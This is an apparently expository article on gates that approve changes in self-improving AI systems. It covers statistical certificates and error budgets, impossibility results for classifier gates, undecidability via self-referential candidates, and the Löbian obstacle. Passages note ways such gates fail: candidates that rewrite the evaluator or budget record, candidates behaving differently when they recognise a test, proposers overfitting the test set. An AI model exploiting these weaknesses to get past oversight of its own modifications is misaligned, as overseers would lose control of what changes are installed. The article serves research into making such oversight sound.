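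If abstaining counts as a loss of 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.05, the expected average loss stays at or below 0.35, even if shifts in the data depend on what the program did earlier. The proof requires fresh, correctly labelled patient data at every step and a known limit on how much any model's expected loss can differ between the present and the recent past. A device that always abstains would also satisfy the guarantee. Because the guarantee covers only the average loss, good months can offset a very bad one.

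### Agents that keep whatever scores higher

Many self-improving language-model agents use a simpler gate, which keeps a change if it raises the score on a small test set. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, measured how often this gate makes wrong decisions. In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models solved school maths problems while another model proposed edits to their prompts. The gate used the same 40 problems every round, and ZayxShawn audited its decisions on a separate set of 120.

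In runs where the agent's answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available, the simple gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes showed no benefit in the audit. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the strongest lost none, even though all of its accepted changes were false improvements.

The proposed replacement, PACE, is a test in the form of a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same problems. If only the candidate solves a problem, the stake grows by half, and if only the incumbent does, the stake halves. Ties leave the stake unchanged. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20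 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the result after every problem and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary test at the 5% level. Statisticians call tests with this property *anytime-valid*.

In the same runs, PACE accepted fewer than one change per run on average. When ZayxShawn planted one real improvement among the proposals, PACE accepted only that improvement every time.

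ZayxShawn makes clear that the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so it would still allow five false approvals on average over 100 worthless candidates. The limit also assumes that the bet is fair for a worthless candidate, which may not be true if the proposer has learned from the same 40 problems. An error budget can be divided without knowing the number of tests in advance by giving later tests smaller shares. ZayxShawn argues that the number must be known, which is true if every test gets an equal share.

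### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The 2026 version of the Statistical Gödel Machine by Wu and colleagues divides its allowed error probability into shrinking shares to limit the chance of *any* false approval over the system's lifetime. It requires statistical evidence where the original Gödel machine required formal proof. Wu and colleagues name several forerunners, including the work on medical software and high-confidence policy improvement. The latter, a 2015 method by Philip Thomas and colleagues, gives probabilistic guarantees for repeated updates to a decision policy.

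Before confirmation attempt k, the system fixes the incumbent, the candidate, the score and a level α_k. It then collects fresh paired observations, each equal to the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same example and lying between −1 and 1. The certificate can be a bet like the one in PACE, averaged over several stake sizes, with the candidate accepted once the bet's accumulated wealth reaches 1/α_k. If the candidate is not a real improvement, the chance of acceptance is at most α_k. So α_k limits the gate's false acceptance rate, where a false acceptance means accepting a candidate that is not an improvement, rather than one that is unsafe. The limit's relevance to safety depends on what the score measures.

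With a total error budget of 0.05, one possible schedule is

α_k = 0.05/[k(k + 1)].

The kth attempt gets an error level of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], so the first gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first K levels add up to 0.05·(1 − 1/(K + 1)). This sum stays below 0.05 however many attempts there are. Failed attempts also use up their share.

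If the developer knows there will be at most 40 attempts, each could instead get a level of 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The shrinking schedule gives the first five attempts higher levels than this and later attempts lower ones, down to 0.00003 at the 40th.

The proof is a union bound:

1. Take any history up to the start of attempt k. It determines whether the candidate is a real improvement, even though the system doesn't know the answer.
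2. If the candidate is an improvement, a false approval is impossible. If it isn't, the gate accepts it with probability at most α_k.
3. Averaged over all histories, the chance of a false approval at attempt k is therefore at most the average value of α_k.
4. The chance of any false approval is at most the sum of these chances, and therefore at most 0.05.

The bound holds even if earlier results influence which candidates the system proposes later, as they inevitably do in self-modification.

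Step 2 needs fresh evidence. Suppose a proposer tries 100 worthless candidates on one dataset and picks the best. If their results are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the best one has a 92% chance of passing. The system may use old data to choose a candidate, but must then confirm it on observations that had no influence on the choice.

If the objective (the score and the distribution of examples) stays fixed, then with probability at least 95% every accepted change is a strict improvement, and the tenth generation is better than the first. This rules out bio-creep in the score, since no small losses are permitted that could add up. If the objective changes, the system could replace A with B because B is faster and later replace B with A because A is more accurate, and both approvals would be correct. Even with a fixed objective, a higher average can hide losses for a minority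 of users or a rare catastrophic failure. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound such losses.

The system must also install exactly the candidate it tested. If it retrains the candidate after the test, or restores an old version and resets the attempt counter, the bound no longer applies. The bound also doesn't apply if a candidate can rewrite the evaluator or the record of the budget, so Wu and colleagues place both outside the part of the system that may change.

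### What the gate gained in tests

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a problem where they knew every true effect. A program approximated 36 integrals with Simpson's rule, which divides the range into intervals. Its score was the share of integrals it got right within a tolerance. It started with 16 intervals and could propose moving up or down a list of seven settings, from 8 to 64. The researchers ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds for each of two tolerances.

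A quick screening compared the candidate with the incumbent on eight randomly drawn integrals. With a tolerance of 0.001, accepting every candidate that passed the screening led to at least one false approval in 76.5% of trajectories, and each of those trajectories included a harmful change. No trajectory had a false approval with the full gate, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%. The gate also raised the final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

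However, the shrinking budget contributed nothing to this result. A gate that tested every candidate at 5%, with no overall limit, also made no false approvals, reached practically the same score and needed slightly fewer evaluations. One likely reason is that with 36 integrals, any harmful change must lower the score by at least 2.8 points, which is fairly easy to detect. With the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no errors, and the full gate reached the same score with three times as many evaluations.

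A second simulation, with artificial changes that were beneficial, neutral or harmful, did show a difference between the gates. The gate with the shrinking budget made a false approval in 0.15% to 0.20% of trajectories, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the gate with a constant 5% level. (If all 40 rounds had independently tested worthless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, the constant-level gate would have made a false approval in 87% of trajectories.) Nearly all of the difference came from neutral changes. Each gate approved a harmful change in at most one trajectory in 2,000.

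Where the improvements were small, the budgeted gate rejected many beneficial changes that the constant-level gate would have accepted. In one setting, the constant-level gate accepted 1.3 beneficial changes per trajectory and the budgeted gate 0.32, so the system lost three quarters of its improvements, mainly to avoid changes that did no harm. This would be a poor tradeoff in many applications. It is easier to justify if a single harmful change could be disastrous, but these simulations contained too few harmful approvals to measure how much the budgeted gate reduces them.

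Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on a real network, an image classifier for 100 categories from the ImageNet collection. They trained it for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), then trained three copies for 20 more epochs at different learning rates and selected the best as the candidate. For the confirmation test, they drew 25,000 images at random, with replacement, from a separate pool. On 3,941 of these, only the candidate was right, and on 954, only the incumbent was. The candidate easily passed at the 0.025 level and became the new incumbent.

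They then trained three copies of the new incumbent. The best copy was 0.43 points better than the incumbent on the development images, but in the confirmation it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On held-out images, it was later only 0.04 points better.

The two confirmations took about a minute of computation in total, compared with about four hours of training, so verification can add little computation when evaluating a network takes much less than training it. Two attempts are too few to show whether the long-run error rate is correct, and a constant 5% level would have led to the same decisions. The certificate also covers accuracy only on that particular pool of images. Fresh random draws keep the certificate valid when the system reuses the pool, but over many generations the network could improve on the pool without improving on other images.

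### How much evidence a shrinking budget requires

For a fixed effect size, the shrinking levels are fairly cheap. Let μ be the true improvement and 1 − β the desired chance of accepting it. For a simple test with a fixed sample size, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have

n > (2/μ²)·(√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

The number of observations needed depends on the level only through a logarithm, so it grows slowly with the number of attempts. For an improvement of μ = 0.1 and an 80% chance of acceptance, the first attempt needs about 2,030 observations, the tenth 3,270, the thousandth 5,770 and the millionth 9,260. The size of the improvement matters much more. If μ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the tenth attempt needs 327,000 observations instead of 3,270.

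If the sample can't grow, the gate instead loses *power*, the chance of accepting a real improvement. Wu and colleagues calculated this loss for a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8. At a constant level of 5%, the stake must reach 20, which takes 290 wins out of 512. The candidate wins 282 on average, with a standard deviation of 11, so it often reaches 290. At the tenth attempt under the shrinking budget, the stake must reach 2,200, which takes 301 wins. The power falls from 28.7% to 4.6%, including the chance of passing at one of two earlier checks.

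This bet is weak for such small improvements, but a better test wouldn't solve the problem. At the tenth attempt, no test with the same level and 512 comparisons could have power above 14.6%, and at the 40th the limit is 4.0%. If the evidence per attempt is capped and certain other conditions hold, the system accepts only finitely many changes, however long it runs.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses levels that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/[k·log²(k + 1)]. At the thousandth attempt, such a schedule allows about six times the error probability of 1/[k(k + 1)]. The evidence needed depends on the logarithm of the error probability, so in the example above it falls by only about 8%, from 5,770 observations to 5,290.

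Sengupta's gate also accounts for the chance that a change will alter the tasks on which people later judge the agent, and it requires a larger measured gain if the candidate's results are distributed very differently from the incumbent's. Sengupta proves no new bounds and leaves open whether the combined system keeps the guarantees of its parts. The design may also keep rejecting changes forever. In the live software-repair experiments, Sengupta left out the gate for harness changes because it took too long to run.

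### The cost of confirming ever smaller gains

As a system approaches the best possible score, the remaining improvements get smaller. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects verification when an agent edits its harness.

The rule separates the tasks that the current system fails from those it already solves. Suppose the system fails 20% of tasks, and the rule allows the expected reward on the other 80% to change by 0.05 on average. In the worst case, this change is entirely a loss and lowers the overall reward by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The improvement on failed tasks must therefore raise the overall reward by more than 0.04 plus an allowance for measurement error. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most 5%, then, again by a union bound, there is a 95% probability that the total improvement is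 at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each accepted step.

The rule creates a performance ceiling. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, an agent that fails 4% of tasks can gain at most 0.04. The rule still sets aside 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 for possible losses, so no candidate could pass, even with perfect measurements. In this example, progress stops at a failure rate of about 4.8%. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the candidate's measured losses instead of the full allowance. It can confirm improvements beyond the ceiling but requires more precise measurements.

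They prove that this precision requires a minimum number of runs of the candidate. Let u be the gap between the incumbent's expected reward and the maximum of 1, and Z the share of outputs classed as failures. (The gap can be smaller than Z because a failed output may still earn partial reward.) They construct two cases that differ only in how the candidate performs on the failed tasks. The candidate raises the overall reward by u/2 in one case and lowers it by u/2 in the other. Any procedure that accepts bad candidates at most one time in eight and the good one at least half the time needs, on average, at least Z/(10u) runs of the candidate in the bad case.

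With Z = 0.2, the lower limit is only two runs at u = 0.01 and 200 at u = 0.0001. Its growth matters more than these small values, since it doubles whenever the gap u halves. For a similar construction, Cai and colleagues show that sample sizes that grow roughly as 1/u² are sufficient, so the number of runs actually needed could grow much faster than the lower limit. The limit also stays the same if the permitted error rate falls below one in eight, so it reflects the extra runs needed as gains shrink, but not those needed as the error budget shrinks.

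Lack of evidence was already a serious obstacle in an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three generation methods produced 288 candidate changes. About 95 appeared to meet a target for improvement and limited change in repeated evaluations on separate tasks, but the gate, with 48 validation tasks per context, accepted only two. The target was looser than the theory requires, because it allowed an average change of 0.5 on tasks already solved and required a contribution of only 0.05 from failed ones. Meeting this target guarantees an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of tasks.

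One rejected candidate turned out to be better. Its estimated contribution on failed tasks was 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but there were so few tasks that the lower confidence bound was only 0.038, so the gate rejected it. Further runs on the separate tasks supported an overall gain of at least 0.056.

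## Limits on automatic gates that approve changes

A gate that spreads an error budget over an endless series of proposals gets stricter over time, so it rejects more good changes. Under some assumptions, no gate can stay within its error budget and still approve enough good changes for the system to keep improving.

### Two conditions in conflict

Scrivens sets two conditions for a gate that judges infinitely many proposals:

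- The false acceptance rates δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on have a finite sum.
- The true acceptance rates have an infinite sum.

If every δ is below 1, the first condition ensures a nonzero chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, but doesn't guarantee that outcome. The second condition rules out a gate that rejects everything. If the true acceptance rates had a finite sum, then with probability one the system would accept only finitely many safe changes and stop improving.

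The sum of the true acceptance rates is the expected number of safe acceptances if every proposal is safe. In practice some proposals are unsafe, so the expected number is lower than this sum.

In Scrivens's model, the gate sees only certain features of a candidate. In some of the robot experiments these were 13 summary numbers, such as the sizes of the controller's weight matrices. A safe controller and an unsafe one can have nearly the same 13 numbers. Let R(x) be how many times more common the features x are among safe candidates than among unsafe ones, let P⁻ be the distribution of features among unsafe candidates, and let A be the set of features that the gate accepts. Then

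true acceptance rate = ∫_A R dP⁻.

Hölder's inequality splits this integral into two factors. For any number a greater than 1,

∫_A R dP⁻ ≤ (∫ Rᵃ dP⁻)^(1/a) · (∫_A dP⁻)^(1 − 1/a).

The integral in the second factor is just δ. The first factor, C, depends on the features but not on the gate, so

true acceptance rate ≤ C·δ^(1 − 1/a).

For example, suppose the features amount to a single score that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for unsafe candidates and on 1 for safe ones. The *separation* Δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, which is 1 here. With a = 3, C is about 2.72. A gate with δ equal to one in a million can accept at most 2.72 × 10⁻⁴ of the safe candidates, or about one in 3,700.

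Suppose the error rates follow a power law, δₙ = c/nᵖ with p greater than 1. The true acceptance rate at step n is then at most a constant divided by n^(p(1 − 1/a)). These bounds have a finite sum if p(1 − 1/a) is greater than 1, which holds for any a above p/(p − 1). So if C is finite for such an a, the true acceptance rates also have a finite sum, and the gate can't meet both conditions. With δₙ = 0.01/n² and a separation of 1, the error rates add up to 1.6% and the true acceptance rates to at most 0.45, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept less than one change on average, no matter how long it ran.

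This argument fails if the error rates shrink more slowly. The rates 1/(n·ln²n) have a finite sum, but raising each one to a power below 1 makes the sum infinite, so Hölder's bound no longer forces acceptances to run out. The conclusion is also false here, although Scrivens calls this a limitation of the proof technique. With two bell curves, the best gate's true acceptance rate exceeds δ by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln(1/δ), so the gate meets both conditions. Scrivens also states that power laws cover all practically relevant risk budgets, but Sengupta's gate uses one of these slower schedules.

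The theorem also assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe candidates stay the same, which is doubtful for a system that changes itself. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions, but the printed condition, p > a, contains an algebra mistake and should be p > a/(a − 1). Scrivens also claims that the extension covers every schedule with a finite sum, but the bound given grows with the number of steps, so it doesn't show that the total is finite.

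### The ceiling for a finite number of proposals

For N proposals and a total error budget B, Scrivens calculates the highest possible sum of true acceptance rates. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best gate for a given δ accepts the candidates with the highest R. With the two bell curves, this means accepting every score above a threshold. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the threshold is −Φ⁻¹(δ), and the gate accepts a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ) of the safe candidates. Each further increase in δ gains less than the one before, so it is best to divide the budget equally. The ceiling is therefore

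N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

With a million proposals, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each proposal gets a δ of 10⁻⁶. Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) is −4.753. Adding the separation gives −3.753, and Φ(−3.753) is 0.0000872. If all the proposals are safe, the gate would accept about 87 of the million on average.

A budget of 1 is generous, since a gate that used it on a million unsafe proposals would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.05, the ceiling falls to about 7.6 acceptances. The ceiling also rises slowly with the number of proposals. With a budget of 1, it is 33 acceptances for ten thousand proposals and 87 for a million.

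Unlike the theorem about infinite sums, the ceiling also applies to slow schedules. Scrivens also says it does not assume that the distributions stay the same. However, its formula contains Δ, so it needs an upper limit on the separation that holds at every step.

### Is the divide between classifiers and verifiers?

Scrivens concludes that gates for self-improving systems should verify changes rather than classify them. The main comparison is between a classifier's ceiling of 87 acceptances and about 500,000 for the ball verifier, which accepts any candidate close enough to a certified one.

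These figures refer to different proposals. The ball verifier succeeded only on changes about 30 times smaller than those given to the other gates. These smaller changes all lay inside the safe ball, so a gate that accepted everything would also have made no mistakes on them.

The impossibility proof assumes overlap, meaning that any set of features with positive probability among safe candidates also has positive probability among unsafe ones. A gate with a δ of zero must then reject practically everything. But there is no overlap in the parameters themselves, because every parameter setting is either safe or unsafe. For example, random changes land in the ball with positive probability, and none of those that do is unsafe if the Lipschitz constant is correct. Overlap arises only when the gate replaces the parameters with less informative features.

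So the bound depends on the information a gate receives. A theorem prover given only the 13 summary numbers would be subject to the same bound as a neural network given them. The ball verifier also sorts candidates into two classes, but it does better because it uses the full parameters, along with a safe centre and a margin from an earlier simulation.

One of Scrivens's own experiments supports this reading. A "safety shield" rejects any candidate that breaks a constraint in simulation. Its false acceptance rates added up to 54 when it used short, partial simulations and to zero when it had access to the full simulation, while its true acceptance rates still added up to 78. Full access also reduced the false acceptance total from 17 to zero for a second gate, modelled on constrained policy optimisation. But the total rose from 34 to 52 for a third gate, based on Lyapunov functions, so more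 information doesn't help if the gate uses it badly.

Scrivens replies that the first two gates were effectively running the full safety check, which is much slower than the ball's distance check. That is true, but the full check took only 0.41 seconds per candidate, so checking a million candidates would take under five days. For a language model, the full check might take far longer, or nobody might know how to perform it. Computing time is then a good reason to prefer a faster verifier, but it doesn't prove an impossibility theorem about classifiers.

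Scrivens also tested 18 classifiers on the robot, and all failed the two conditions. One fixed neural network accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, barely better than chance. Another, which the system kept retraining, rejected every change after step 42. A deeper network classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly, but the sum of its false acceptance rates on new candidates still exceeded 50.

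These results show that the learned gates were poor, but they hardly test the theorem. A gate with a constant δ fails the first condition whatever features it uses. Several of the classifiers also took all 240 raw parameters as input. Safe and unsafe candidates don't overlap in that space, so the theorem doesn't apply there, and those classifiers failed because they hadn't learned where the boundary lies.

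### What independent evidence would buy

If the limit comes from a lack of information, a gate can raise it by collecting more. Suppose each evaluation of a candidate gives a score with standard deviation 1, which averages Δ for a safe candidate and 0 for an unsafe one, and suppose the errors of different evaluations are independent. The average of k scores has a standard deviation of 1/√k, so the separation grows from Δ to Δ√k. The gate accepts half of the safe candidates when Δ√k equals −Φ⁻¹(δ), which gives

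k = (Φ⁻¹(δ)/Δ)².

For a δ of 10⁻⁶, this is (4.753/Δ)². Scrivens measured separations of 0.059, 0.062 and 0.091 on three simulated robots. The table gives the ceiling for a million proposals, with a budget of 1 and one evaluation per proposal. It also gives the number of independent evaluations needed to raise the acceptance rate for safe candidates to 50%.

| Separation | Ceiling with one evaluation | Evaluations per candidate for 50% acceptance |
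|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 1.3 | about 6,500 |
| 0.091 | 1.6 | about 2,700 |
| 1 | 87 | 23 |
| 2 | about 2,900 | 6 |

A single evaluation is nearly useless at the measured separations. A gate that accepted each proposal at random with a one-in-a-million chance would average one acceptance per million proposals. Running thousands of evaluations per candidate may be practical in a fast simulator, but probably not if each one is a long task or needs a human expert.

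Once the gate can run enough evaluations for the first proposal, stricter error levels require few more. With a separation of 1 and error levels of 0.05/[n(n + 1)], the first proposal needs four evaluations and the millionth needs 56. A gate that kept adding evaluations at this rate would accept at least half of all safe candidates indefinitely, and its false acceptance rates would add up to 0.05. It would meet both of Scrivens's conditions without contradicting the theorem, which assumes a fixed amount of information about each candidate, because this gate collects more information about later candidates.

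These results assume that the evaluations' errors are independent. Measuring the size of a weight matrix a thousand times gives the same number each time, so the repeats add no information. Evaluations can also share errors because they use similar prompts, because the judges are language models trained on similar data, or because the candidate behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the errors of any two evaluations have a correlation of 0.1, the separation cannot exceed Δ/√0.1, or 3.2 when Δ is 1. Even with unlimited evaluations, a gate with a δ of 10⁻⁶ would then accept at most 5.6% of safe candidates. To accept 50%, it would need a correlation below about 0.044.

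Scrivens argues that an ensemble of classifiers can't escape the bound, because the ensemble is itself a classifier. This is correct if all its members use the same features. If each member adds independent evidence, the ensemble has a larger separation, which raises its upper bound.

### The same limit for a statistical gate

Wu and colleagues find a similar limit for gates like the Statistical Gödel Machine, which collect fresh evidence for each attempt and divide a lifetime error budget among the attempts. Their Proposition 1 assumes that any possible set of evidence is at most C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a candidate that brings no improvement, with the same C for every attempt.

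At attempt k, the gate would accept the useless candidate with probability at most α_k, so it accepts the actual candidate with probability at most C·α_k. If the levels α_k add up to at most 0.05, the expected number of acceptances over infinitely many attempts is at most 0.05·C, so the number of acceptances is finite with probability one.

In Hölder's bound, this is the case where the exponent 1 − 1/a rises to 1. The result therefore covers every schedule with a finite sum, including the slow ones. Slow schedules were an exception with the bell curves only because no finite C exists there, since a high enough score can be any number of times more likely for a safe candidate than for an unsafe one.

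Wu and colleagues show that C is at most 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, for an attempt with at most 512 comparisons, each a win or a loss. They point out that a bound this large has no practical meaning. The bound becomes informative if the improvements are small. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and no candidate's average result differs from zero by more than 0.01, C is at most 1.01⁵¹², or about 163. The gate then accepts at most about eight changes on average, however long it runs.

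Capping the number of observations isn't enough if a single observation can be arbitrarily informative, as with the bell curves. The proposition also requires the test to stay within its error level at every point in the history, including points where the actual candidate is a real improvement. Wu and colleagues stress that not every system with a lifetime error limit has to stop improving. The result doesn't cover a gate that collects more evidence as its error levels shrink.

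### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Another limit applies no matter how much evidence the gate collects. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the incumbent, the candidate and the gate as computer programs. The gate must always finish and give an answer. A program scores 1 if it eventually halts and outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. The gate should accept exactly the candidates that score higher than the incumbent.

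Suppose such a gate exists, and let the incumbent be a program that halts and outputs 0. Someone then proposes a candidate that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and on its own code.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects this candidate. If it accepts, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement. If it rejects, the candidate scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. The candidate can refer to its own code because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the theory of computation.

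The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take at least two values. For example, if safe behaviour scores 1 and unsafe behaviour scores 0, no gate can accept every safe replacement for an unsafe program while rejecting every unsafe replacement.

In a second theorem, Moser and colleagues show that a system also cannot meet the weaker requirement of finding some improvement in a list of proposals, instead of judging every candidate correctly. This holds even if the searcher can read the code that generates the list. The first proposal on their list runs the searcher and outputs 0 if the searcher picks it, and 1 otherwise. All other proposals are copies of the incumbent. The searcher therefore picks a failure if it chooses the first proposal, and misses the only improvement if it chooses another or none.

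Adding randomness to a gate doesn't avoid this limit. Suppose a gate can flip coins, and only has to accept each improvement with probability at least two thirds and everything else with probability at most one third. Since the gate always finishes, it can make only finitely many sequences of coin flips for a given candidate. A deterministic program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a perfect gate, which the first theorem rules out. The Statistical Gödel Machine doesn't contradict this result, because it limits only false acceptances and doesn't guarantee that every improvement is accepted.

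Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, so a guarantee for *all* candidates is still false. A proposer may also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions. If the gate has a memory, some candidate defeats it in each state it can be in. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a human, since a human isn't a computable procedure in their model. (If a program could reproduce the human's judgments, the theorem would apply to this gate as well.)

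The paper verifies its three main theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so an error in the deductions is unlikely and the assumptions matter more. The theorems show that every gate fails on at least one candidate, but not that such candidates are common or that a real system would propose one.

### Limits on time and proposals

The problem disappears if the score itself has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the system considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. In their third theorem, Moser and colleagues show that the gate can then generate and test every proposal. With 1,000 proposals, 10,000 steps to generate each one and a million steps to test it, this takes about a billion steps. The gate accepts only programs that improve this score, and it finds an improvement if the list contains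 one.

The candidate that runs the gate is no longer a problem. The gate has to simulate programs for up to T steps, so running it takes more than T steps. The candidate therefore exceeds the time limit and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

The limits can grow with the incumbent or the list of proposals, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance. But the guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of accepted updates in which this score rises while the true score falls.

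If the agent interacts with an environment, Moser and colleagues require a limit on the number of actions, finitely many possible actions and observations, a time limit for each action, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The gate can then calculate the expected reward exactly, but this may take an enormous amount of computation. With ten possible observations per step, 20 steps give up to 10²⁰ histories. If the rewards are arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always decide whether one expected reward is greater than another, because it may be unable to tell a tiny difference from none. The gate can still accept a candidate when an approximation proves that the gain exceeds some minimum.

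### Why a proof-checking gate misses improvements

A gate can also avoid false acceptances without a time limit on the score by accepting a candidate only when given a proof that the candidate is better. Checking a finished proof always takes finite time, and if the proof system is sound, the gate never accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement. The Gödel machine works this way.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only proven improvements must miss infinitely many others. A program could list every pair of incumbent and candidate that the gate can ever accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list exactly the pairs in which the candidate is better. If the gate missed only finitely many of those pairs, we could add them to the first program and get a complete list, which is impossible.

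With this score, the difficulty lies with the incumbent. An incumbent may score 0 because it runs forever, and there may be no proof that it does. If we already know that the incumbent fails, a record of the candidate halting with output 1 is a complete proof of improvement, so every improvement has a proof that the gate would accept. (The gate in the first theorem has no such record to check, and can't wait indefinitely for one.)

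If "safe" means that a program *never* performs some action, a finite record of its behaviour can prove that it is unsafe but not that it is safe. No program can list all the safe programs, so a sound proof-checking gate will fail to approve infinitely many safe candidates, even if everything about the current program is known. The system may still improve, because the gate may accept infinitely many other safe candidates.

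### Rice's theorem and systems built from verified parts

These limits are closely related to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others don't, no program can always decide correctly whether a given program has it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed incumbent, their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and the result about searching goes beyond Rice's theorem.

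Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for *every* program, so it doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that the theorem also covers only behaviour. A property of a program's description, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, can be decidable. A gate can therefore accept only candidates that follow certain construction rules, and if someone has proved that everything built by those rules is safe, the gate never accepts an unsafe candidate.

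*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) responds to undecidability by proposing to build systems only from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. This can produce an infinite family of systems, all with the property. In a system that modifies itself this way, the property would be an invariant. But a gate that enforces this rule rejects every safe system that can't be built from these parts.

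One of the paper's examples is running time. Every layer of an ordinary feed-forward network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers finishes. If the input has L bits, we can in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ inputs, so the problem is decidable but brute force is infeasible. The paper's more practical suggestion is a filter, in which a separate "judge" program checks each output and the system replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless default. Every output then passes the judge, however the network changes, but somebody has to write a judge that captures what people want.

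Melo and colleagues also explain how loops break this guarantee. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of tokens always finishes, but an agent that calls it repeatedly may run forever. A judge that approves each output separately also gives no guarantee about a long sequence of outputs. They therefore want the whole system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example by using a global counter.

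The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), claims too much. For example, a program can receive a number n and report whether some other computation finishes within n steps. This program always halts, but deciding whether it reports "yes" for some n is the halting problem, which is undecidable. Halting makes such questions decidable only if the number of possible inputs is also finite, as it is for the image network. In the preprint, Melo and colleagues say that decidability is a starting point and not a solution, since a system that always halts can still be misaligned.

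## Logical strength lost when a system proves its successor safe

A proof-checking gate avoids false acceptances only if everything its proof system proves is true, and the system that runs the gate can't prove this about its own proof system. That limit doesn't affect a one-off decision, but it becomes a problem when the system has to approve a successor that will also rely on such proofs.

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber published in 2003, consists of code that interacts with the environment and a proof searcher. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment as far as the designer knows it, and a utility function, which measures how well things go. The machine installs a rewrite of its code only after proving that installing it now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the current program running. The current program would keep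 looking for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for a better one.

Some rewrites are easy to judge this way. If a rewrite replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, the machine can prove that both always give the same output. It is harder to judge a rewrite that changes how the program decides on later rewrites, because its value depends on decisions that nobody has worked out yet. The natural argument is that the new program will make only changes that it has proved to be good, so those changes will be good. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a system can't use this argument for a successor with the same axioms. ("Tiling" means that a system approves successors like itself, which do the same in turn, as tiles repeat across a floor.)

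### The step from "provable" to "true"

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Suppose T includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We can then encode programs and proofs as numbers and make statements about them in T. We write □φ for "T proves φ".

The incumbent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and the candidate follows the same rule with the same T. The incumbent would like to argue as follows:

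1. The candidate takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So if the candidate takes b, then □(b is safe).
3. If □(b is safe), then b is safe.
4. So if the candidate takes b, then b is safe.

The first two lines follow from the candidate's code. The argument fails at the third line, which goes from "provable" to "true". A person who trusts T accepts this step immediately, but Löb's theorem of 1955 states:

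If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove the third line only for actions it can already prove safe. If T proved the line for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the unsafe ones.

To prove Löb's theorem, we assume that T proves □φ → φ and construct a sentence L that refers to itself. T then proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), because T can turn a proof of L into a proof of □L → φ.
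3. □L → □□L, because T can check a proof of L and so prove that one exists.
4. □L → □φ, by combining the previous two lines.
5. □L → φ, by the assumption.
6. L, because L is equivalent to the previous line.
7. □L, because T has just proved L.
8. φ, from □L and □L → φ.

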